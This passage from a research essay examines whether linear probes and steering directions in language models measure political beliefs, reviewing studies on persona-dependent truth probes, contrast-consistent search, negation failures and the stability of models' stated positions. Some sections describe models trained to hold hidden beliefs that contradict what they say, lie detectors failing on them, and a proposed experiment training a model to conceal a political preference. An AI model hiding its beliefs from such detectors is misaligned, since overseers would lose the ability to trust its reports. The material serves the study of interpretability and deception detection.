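Kozlowski and colleagues didn't test a fixed *political* probe this way. The tweet probe could easily be tested by scoring the same tweets with the model playing a Democrat and then a Republican, and comparing the AUCs. A probe that detects only which side a tweet is on should rank the tweets the same way under both personas. If the probe partly detects whether the model's current character would agree with the tweet, it should do much worse under one of the personas.

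### Directions that flip during a conversation

A model can also take on a role gradually, without an instruction at the start. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B, an instruct model from Google. They trained a probe on the model's activation at the "yes" or "no" answer to simple factual questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum.

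The researchers began with a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model starts to give wrong answers on purpose. By the end, the factuality probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones, and an ethics probe's scores reversed too. The researchers suspected that the factuality probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included. The new probe had to identify true answers whether or not the model was inverting them.

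They then replayed a conversation in which a model talks about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions, and eventually describes itself as a god. The retrained probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, so the probe again followed what the model would say. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect.

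In a scripted argument between two language models about consciousness, the factuality scores flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. The scores hardly changed after a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. The flips were slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The researchers tested only a few conversations because each needed its own set of questions.

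The effect of steering also depended on the conversation. In a separate experiment, steering along one direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no". After the one about consciousness, it made "yes" more likely, as intended. So a steering vector tested in one long conversation may behave differently in another.

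A single preceding sentence can change a truth probe's output. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before a statement and measured this change. Some change is desirable, since the statement that the children in a picture are wet becomes more credible if a description says they are playing in water. But irrelevant premises also changed the output. For a logistic regression probe trained without premises on Llama-2 7B, a line of random characters changed the output as much as the relevant premise did, on average.

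Schouten and colleagues also compared a base model, OLMo-7B, with its instruct version. In the later layers, whether the text asserted or denied the premise had a larger effect on the instruct model's probes than on the base model's. They suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to treat statements in its input as true. If that holds for politics, a user's slanted remarks might shift a political probe's output more in an instruct model than in a base model.

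### Training probes across contexts

One remedy is to train the probe in many contexts at once. A toy example, in which the model represents each statement with two numbers, shows why this can work. The first number is 1 for a conservative statement and −1 for a liberal one. The second is 1 if the model, in its current role, would agree with the statement, and −1 if it wouldn't. With no persona, the model leans liberal.

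| Statement | No persona | Conservative persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Liberal | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

A mean difference computed with no persona is (2, −2), which mixes slant with disagreement. Under the conservative persona, the dot product of this direction with every statement is zero, so the probe can't separate the two sides. If the training data include both conditions, the conservative average is (1, 0), the liberal average is (−1, 0), and the difference is (2, 0). This direction separates the sides in both conditions, because agreement is no longer correlated with slant and cancels out in the averages.

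This works only if the activations contain something that tracks the label in every context, as the first entry does here. It also protects only against the kinds of change that appear in the training data. If a third context, perhaps a request for satire, reversed the first entry, the improved probe would fail there.

Schouten and colleagues found that training probes with premises present roughly halved the effect of irrelevant text. For the same type of probe on Llama-2 7B, the effect of random characters fell from 1.04 to about 0.52 times that of the real premise, and the effect of an unrelated premise fell from 0.90 to 0.58 times. The results from Lampinen and colleagues are less encouraging, because training their probes on opposite day didn't prevent the flips in the later conversations.

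One added context is a small sample, and more varied training data may help probes generalise. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which truth probes trained on one task failed on others but generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction the probe found, and could make it generalise better to other factual tasks. Fixing the instruction takes less work than collecting 40 datasets, but it is only possible where the experimenter controls the prompt.

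Kozlowski and colleagues leave open whether a probe could work well across contexts, and the answer may depend on the concept. Training a probe across personas requires a label that stays the same when the persona changes. A tweet's author belongs to the same party whatever role the model is playing, and a claim about election fraud is true or false regardless. The morality of abortion or gun ownership has no agreed label, so whoever trains the probe would have to choose a side.

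Political orientation is one of the easier cases to test. A researcher could run the congressional tweets through Llama under a dozen personas, with and without the chat format, and after different conversations, keeping the party labels fixed. The probe's training data should leave out some of these contexts, as well as some politicians, to test whether the probe generalizes. If it still ranked tweets correctly in the contexts it hadn't been trained on, its scores could be compared across contexts. If it didn't, a score from a conversation would need to be checked against the scores of known liberal and conservative texts placed in that same conversation.

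## Whether a political direction amounts to a political belief

If a probe ranked tweets correctly even for politicians, subjects and personas left out of its training data, it would be a reliable measure of something political, but we still wouldn't know whose politics it measured. The direction might summarise which words occur together, describe the politics of whoever a text is about, or reflect a position the model takes when it answers as an assistant.

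### Three readings of the same direction

The case for the word-pattern reading begins with pre-training, when a model receives only text and comes to place words with similar surroundings close together, as Grindrod explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026). "Death tax" and "border security" appear in the same speeches, while "living wage" and "reproductive rights" appear in others. Even if the model didn't represent what a tax is, a line from one cluster to the other would predict a speaker's party, and pushing activations along it would swap one vocabulary for the other. A politician's name would also fall somewhere on the line, because it appears in the same articles as one side's phrases.

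Grindrod, who defends a holistic view of meaning, wouldn't treat this as a debunking. On that view, words get part of their meaning from their relations to one another, so a pattern in how people use political words already carries some political meaning. But having a view about taxes takes much more than knowing what political words mean.

Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, tested a simple version of this reading, in which a model only tracks word frequencies. They described a world of thinking triangles, squares and pentagons, where shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join the ruling council and no shape chooses its angles. They asked seven models what would make this world just according to John Rawls, an egalitarian philosopher, or Robert Nozick, a libertarian. One model applied the theories with some sophistication, while others gave confused or generic answers.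 Asghari and Biały had found no earlier text that combined either philosopher with geometric shapes, so word frequencies alone are unlikely to explain the good answers. However, they graded the answers themselves. They also examined no activations, so their results don't connect the good answers to a political direction.

The second possibility is that the direction is part of how the language model represents *other people's* politics. Pre-training rewards such a representation, and the probes that Kim and colleagues trained on lawmakers' names fit this reading well.

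Models' knowledge of other people also seems to go beyond famous names. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026), four OpenAI models received descriptions of 3,880 Czech adults, including their age, district, income and interest in politics. Each model estimated how likely each person was to vote in the 2021 election and to choose each party. The combined estimates came close to the official result and recovered the country's main political blocs.

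No respondent was named, so the models could not have used memorised information about individuals. They may well have learned the election result in training, since it was public before their training data ended, and Neruda and colleagues ran extra prompts without any profile to measure this. The models' estimates about voters were also crude in places. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, gave 61% of the respondents zero probability of having voted.

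The direction may also include the stance of the assistant persona, the character that answers users in a chat. Assistant training rewards a fairly uniform manner of answering, which could also produce fairly uniform positions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Motoki and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with its answers when it impersonated each US party. The ordinary answers correlated with the Democratic ones at 0.957 and with the Republican ones at −0.118. Bland answers that everyone accepts would have correlated positively with both, so the result suggests a Democratic lean.

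All three readings could be true at once. A model could build its knowledge of people out of word patterns, then represent the assistant as one more person with political opinions. The direction would be relevant to the model's own views if the assistant had a steady position on it and the model's answers depended on that position.

### Facts have an answer key and values do not

Political talk mixes claims about facts with claims about values. "Massive fraud decided the 2020 US election" is about facts, and it is false. "The rich should pay more tax" is about values, and people who agree on every relevant fact can still disagree about it. Claims about values have no answer key that all sides accept.

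This makes a political probe harder to validate than a truth probe. Someone training a truth probe can pick facts that a capable model almost certainly gets right, such as the capital of France, so the correct answer is also a good guess at what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out what a speaker of an unknown language thinks, where it makes sense to start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy.

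No single label for "the rich should pay more tax" records both its political side and whether it is true. Party labels record what Democrats and Republicans say, so a probe that predicts them perfectly shows that the activations distinguish the two sides, but not whether the model agrees with either. Many factual claims in politics are also too disputed to label as true or false. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment as an example of a sentence too debatable to label.

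Economists sometimes measure people's beliefs by offering bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Betting can't measure values even in humans, because no future event will settle whether the rich should pay more tax.

### Truth probes that failed on negated sentences

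Probing for truth is easier than probing for political belief, yet truth probes often fail. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30B, an older model from Meta. The probe is a small neural network that uses the model's activation near the end of a sentence to estimate whether the sentence is true. They trained it on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on a subject left out of the training data and on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They did this for three late layers of the model.

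| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, no negated set in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on the other subject's negations | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a sentence and its negation the same way, and would get roughly 18% of the negated facts right. The observed accuracy of 37 to 41% suggests that the probes partly ignored it. The bottom row is the most damaging result, because those probes were trained on the original version of every test sentence and still did little better than chance.

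Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes found something that usually accompanies truth in the training sentences. Their candidates include "true and commonly believed", "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia" and "believed by person X". More varied data can rule out some of these, but sentences with undisputed labels will still tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify.

The same test would be easy to run on the existing political probes. "The government should ban assault rifles" and "The government should not ban assault rifles" use nearly the same words but express opposite positions. If a probe gave both sentences the same score, it would be much more plausible that the probe detects word patterns rather than political positions.

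### Consistent answers from a partisan

Burns and colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which trains a probe without any labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and records one activation for the version ending in "Yes" and another for the version ending in "No". The probe's outputs for these two, $p^+$ and $p^-$, should behave like the probabilities of a claim and its denial. CCS therefore minimises

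$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving 0.5 to both.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimize the CCS loss. This limits what CCS can show about political values, even though it seems well suited to them because it needs no answer key. Let $h$ be 1 for questions to which a loyal Democrat would answer yes and 0 for the rest, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The first term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. One of the two outputs is always zero, so the second term is zero too. A probe for what Democrats or Republicans think can therefore reach the same minimum loss as a probe for the truth, because a committed partisan of either side answers consistently.

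The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it film reviews and asked whether each was positive, but added a sentence in which a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, they described Alice's general outlook and left her opinion on each question implicit. A talk about the work, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes this Alice as an anti-capitalist who always answers questions about companies incorrectly. About half of the CCS probes learned her answers instead of the correct ones.

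Levinstein and Herrmann had also tried CCS and got accuracies of 50 to 57%. At the last layer, their probe gave plain sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

Most political probes are trained with labels, so these experiments don't show that those probes have learned the wrong thing. The Alice experiment does show that a character's opinion can be easier to read from a model's activations than the fact the opinion is about. In a short discussion post, Farquhar and colleagues say they tend to think, with 70% confidence, that other unsupervised methods based on consistency won't be directly useful for AI alignment either.

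### Attempts since 2025

In *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues followed up on the Alice experiments with real political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B about the statements' accuracy, but most of the methods they tested sorted the statements by political leaning instead. A method that combines several directions avoided this mistake on the political statements, but not on a second dataset about toxic comments.

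They also mixed solutions to maths problems with liberal and conservative value statements. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the values. Many methods were at least as confident about the values as about the maths. One method, which repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples, marked every liberal statement as correct.

These experiments used base models, so if the models already treat liberal answers as correct, that part of the lean can't come from the assistant persona. But the feedback loop may exaggerate the lean, since a slight initial preference can grow with every round until all the labels agree.

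von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 of their answers. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the false answers. The failures were worst when the true and false answers came from the same character, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting which character was speaking. This agrees with the persona-dependent truth readings that Kozlowski and colleagues found on contested political claims.

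These studies leave it unclear what the model believed while it was playing a character. To address this, Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning, and Cooney checked that they carried over to new tasks. All the detectors using activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

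Cooney's design could provide the ground truth that is missing for political values. A researcher could train a model to favour lower taxes, for example, and to conceal this preference, confirm that the preference affects new tasks, and then test whether a probe trained on politicians' names detects it. Success would show that the probe can detect the model's own stance, at least when training has instilled it.

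A simpler improvement is to let a probe classify statements as neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing truth probes rest on three flawed assumptions, and proposes a probe with more than two classes. Probing for political values requires something like this, because a two-class truth probe will place "the rich should pay more tax" somewhere between true and false even if the model treats it as neither.

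### Whether predicting text leaves room for beliefs

A sceptic could reject the whole project of attributing beliefs to language models. Emily Bender and colleagues called these models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together words without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts sequences of words, so it has no beliefs in the full sense and contains knowledge the way an encyclopedia does.

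Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit and still have beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict text. They don't claim that models do this. Accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some environments, so they regard the question as largely empirical.

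Their argument works less well for political values than for facts. Knowing that Paris is in France helps to predict text by almost anyone. Favouring higher taxes does not help to predict anyone's text, though knowing who favours them helps a great deal. So the pressure that Levinstein and Herrmann describe would lead a base model to represent other people's politics in detail, but would not particularly push it towards a position of its own. Any pressure towards one would have to come from later training or from an imbalance in its pretraining text.

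### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a pattern in a model's activations is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They had factual beliefs in mind. Each standard poses a problem for political directions, sometimes because of the evidence and sometimes because the standard doesn't fit them.

Accuracy requires the pattern to be right about questions the model should be able to answer. Values have no correct answers to check against, and using party labels instead tests the pattern against other people's opinions. Levinstein and Herrmann use an analogy to show why an informative probe isn't enough. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about the stock market. You can forecast prices well by reversing everything he tells you, but he doesn't believe your forecasts and goes on buying the wrong stocks. A political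 probe can likewise extract information from a model accurately even if the model's behavior doesn't depend on what the probe measures.

Coherence requires logically related claims to get suitably related readings. If a model accepts that Paris is in France, it should reject the claim that Paris is not in France, and rewording either claim shouldn't change its reading. But a political direction measures how conservative a statement is, and slant doesn't follow the rules of logic. "The minimum wage should be $15" is a left-wing statement in the United States. Someone who wants no minimum wage and someone who wants $20 would both reject it, so its denial has no definite place between left and right. Logic also doesn't determine the score of a mixed statement such as "taxes should rise and abortion should be illegal".

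A model's agreement with political statements should obey logic. A model with political beliefs would accept some of these statements and reject others, and a direction could represent slant accurately without containing that information. The model's political views would be the pattern of what it accepts, so finding them would require measuring both each statement's slant and whether the model agrees with it. Most political probes measure only slant. The truth and morality probes of Kozlowski and colleagues come closer to measuring agreement, though only for the persona the model is adopting at the time.

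Uniformity requires that the same method of reading work across subjects. If a direction stood for truth in geography and falsehood in biology, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two different codes. They see some evidence against uniformity even for plain facts, since Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. A failure of uniformity would not be very informative for slant, because a person can be left-wing about wages and right-wing about religion without being confused. It would be a real problem for agreement, because if the direction for "the model agrees" differed between taxes and guns, a probe trained on taxes would not show whether the model agreed with claims about guns.

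The use criterion requires the model to rely on the pattern as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an experimenter pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended the newspaper, the push would have made its advice worse in the way a false belief would. The political steering experiments meet a weaker standard, because they show only that steering changes the model's essays. Steering along a direction that represented vocabulary or a character's opinions would change them too.

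A harder test would be whether pushing a model to the right changes which of two city budgets it chooses, when the budgets contain no political terms. If it did, the direction would be guiding a decision and not just an opinion. But the umbrella test depends on whether the advice gets worse, and people of different politics disagree about which budget is worse. Decision theory separates beliefs about how things are from desires about how they should be. A political value has at least as much in common with a desire as with a belief, so a direction that guided such choices might be better described as a preference.

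### Whose view an assistant's answer would be

Even if an assistant gives the same political answers whenever someone asks, whether those answers are the model's own depends on what we think an assistant is.

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a system that plays a character. It compares the chatbot to someone playing twenty questions who never settles on an object, but keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones and at the end names any object that fits them all. A model similarly keeps many possible characters open, and generating the reply again can bring out a different one. On this account, a political statement belongs to the character rather than the model. A direction that tracked such statements would be tracking the character's politics, and finding it would not by itself show that the model holds a political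 view.

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, also starts from characters. Pre-training teaches a model to portray many of them, and later training selects and refines one, the Assistant. On this account, one predicts what the system will do by asking what the Assistant is like. "The model's own view" can then mean a stable trait of the Assistant. A liberal answer in an ordinary chat might reflect such a trait, but one given under instructions to play a Democrat wouldn't. The paper leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for.

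The two accounts differ less over the experiments than over what to call the result. On both, the Assistant's politics can lie on the same direction as everybody else's, since the model would be using what it has learned about people to portray the Assistant. The accounts would differ in substance if a political position persisted whichever character the model was playing. For example, a model playing a conservative might resemble an actor who disagrees with his lines, with activations that contain both the character's position and, along another direction, the position the model gives when nobody has assigned it a role.

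*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* avoids the question of belief by defining ideology as a pattern of expressed positions, much as NOMINATE does with legislators' votes. Unlike a legislator, who is the same person in every vote, a model can answer as a voter, a judge or a member of Congress. The paper therefore describes each model as having a family of response patterns, one for each role and set of instructions, rather than a single underlying ideology.

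### How stable the stated positions are

If a political position is a trait of the Assistant, it should survive a change of wording. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models' positions often didn't. Most earlier studies had made models choose one of the fixed answers on the Political Compass test. The positions changed when models could answer freely, and they also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and on small changes to the wording of the statements. Those models are now old, and later studies find more stability, though how much depends on what the experimenters vary.

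*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 congressional bills, among other tasks. Agreement between repeated runs was almost perfect, with a median kappa above 0.95 (kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance). This is weak evidence of conviction, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, and at that setting a model repeats itself almost exactly on any subject. Better evidence is that the answers stayed largely the same when the researchers shuffled the order of the options, except in the smallest model, and that the main conclusions held when they dropped the instruction to play a role.

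A model can give stable answers to each question without having a consistent ideology. A single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on some issues and to the right of committed Republicans on others, and these positions partly cancelled out in its overall score. This inconsistency doesn't rule out having political views, since many people hold political views without being consistent. The paper cites research in which fewer than 20% of voters are ideologically consistent.

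Alali and colleagues varied the prompts much more. They asked nine models about 24 political issues, mostly concerning Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They asked each question directly, with an argument for the opposing side, with arguments for both sides, with the framing reversed, and in local languages. The model's stance stayed the same across all variations in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, or 55%. If the models had answered at random each time, fewer than 20 pairs would have been stable.

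| | Issues with a changed stance, out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Grok-3-mini | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 |
| Average of the nine models | 10.9 |

Most probing studies use models close in size to Mistral-7B, so the political directions researchers know best may come from models with some of the least stable positions.

Some of these changes are not real inconsistencies. One pair of questions asks whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a person could sensibly answer yes to both. A model that changes its answer after reading a good argument may also just be responding to the argument. The effect of language is harder to reconcile with a stable belief. Translation was the most effective way to change a stance, and models tended to favour the side whose language the question used, but a view about who owns an island shouldn't depend on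 whether someone asks in Greek or Turkish. The word-pattern reading would explain this result. So would the possibility that the language model represents other people's views, guesses the user's nationality and answers to suit.

Whether tests should force a model to pick a side remains in dispute. Members of Congress also have to vote yea or nay, and without a common set of answers nobody could place models and legislators on one scale. But people rarely talk to chatbots that way. The persona accounts also suggest that if training has given the Assistant the habit of setting out both sides, an order to pick one may bring out some other character, whose politics the test would then measure. Asking a model to defend its forced answer in a new conversation, or to act on it in an unrelated task, would help show whether the answer belongs to the Assistant.

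### Predicting the assistant's answers from other people's

Researchers could train a probe on named politicians, then use it to predict the model's own answers on issues left out of the probe's training data. This could help show whether the direction represents the assistant's own stance or describes only other people.

A researcher would train the probe on activations recorded just before the model answers as various lawmakers, on about twenty issues. The researcher would then ask about new issues without assigning a role, and record the probe's score just before the model starts its reply. Raters who don't know the scores would judge how far left or right the model's answers are, over many wordings of each question. If the direction includes the assistant's stance, the scores should predict which issues the model answers further to the left and which further to the right.

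The raw scores would be misleading, because a question about the border probably scores as conservative no matter who answers it. The researcher could correct for this by subtracting the average score for a balanced group of politicians answering the same question. These figures are invented.

| Issue | Score, assistant | Average score, politicians | Difference | Assistant's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
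| Border security | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | left of centre |
| Child care | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | right of centre |
| Nuclear power | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | centre |

The raw scores are backwards on the first two issues, while the differences are correct on all three. A real test would need far more issues and a model whose positions vary between them. Many models should qualify, since *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports a spread of positions.

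If the probe worked for new politicians on new issues but not for the assistant, the direction would describe other people's politics, and the model's own answers would have to depend on something else. If it worked for both, the assistant would have a place on the same scale as the politicians. However, the probe could work for the assistant only because the activations just before the reply already contain the slant of the next few words. To test whether the assistant's answers depend on the direction, researchers could steer the assistant along it by the small differences in the table and check whether its answers move by about as much as the politicians' answers differ.

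The probing studies by Kim and colleagues, Nourji, Zhang and Tam did not include this test. Kim and colleagues came closest when they applied their name-trained probes to essays that the models wrote without instructions to take a side, but they read the scores while the model was writing, when its own words could already reveal the slant. In a behavioural counterpart to the test, Motoki and colleagues found that ChatGPT's default answers resembled those it gave when impersonating a Democrat, but they did not examine whether the same activations produced both sets of answers.
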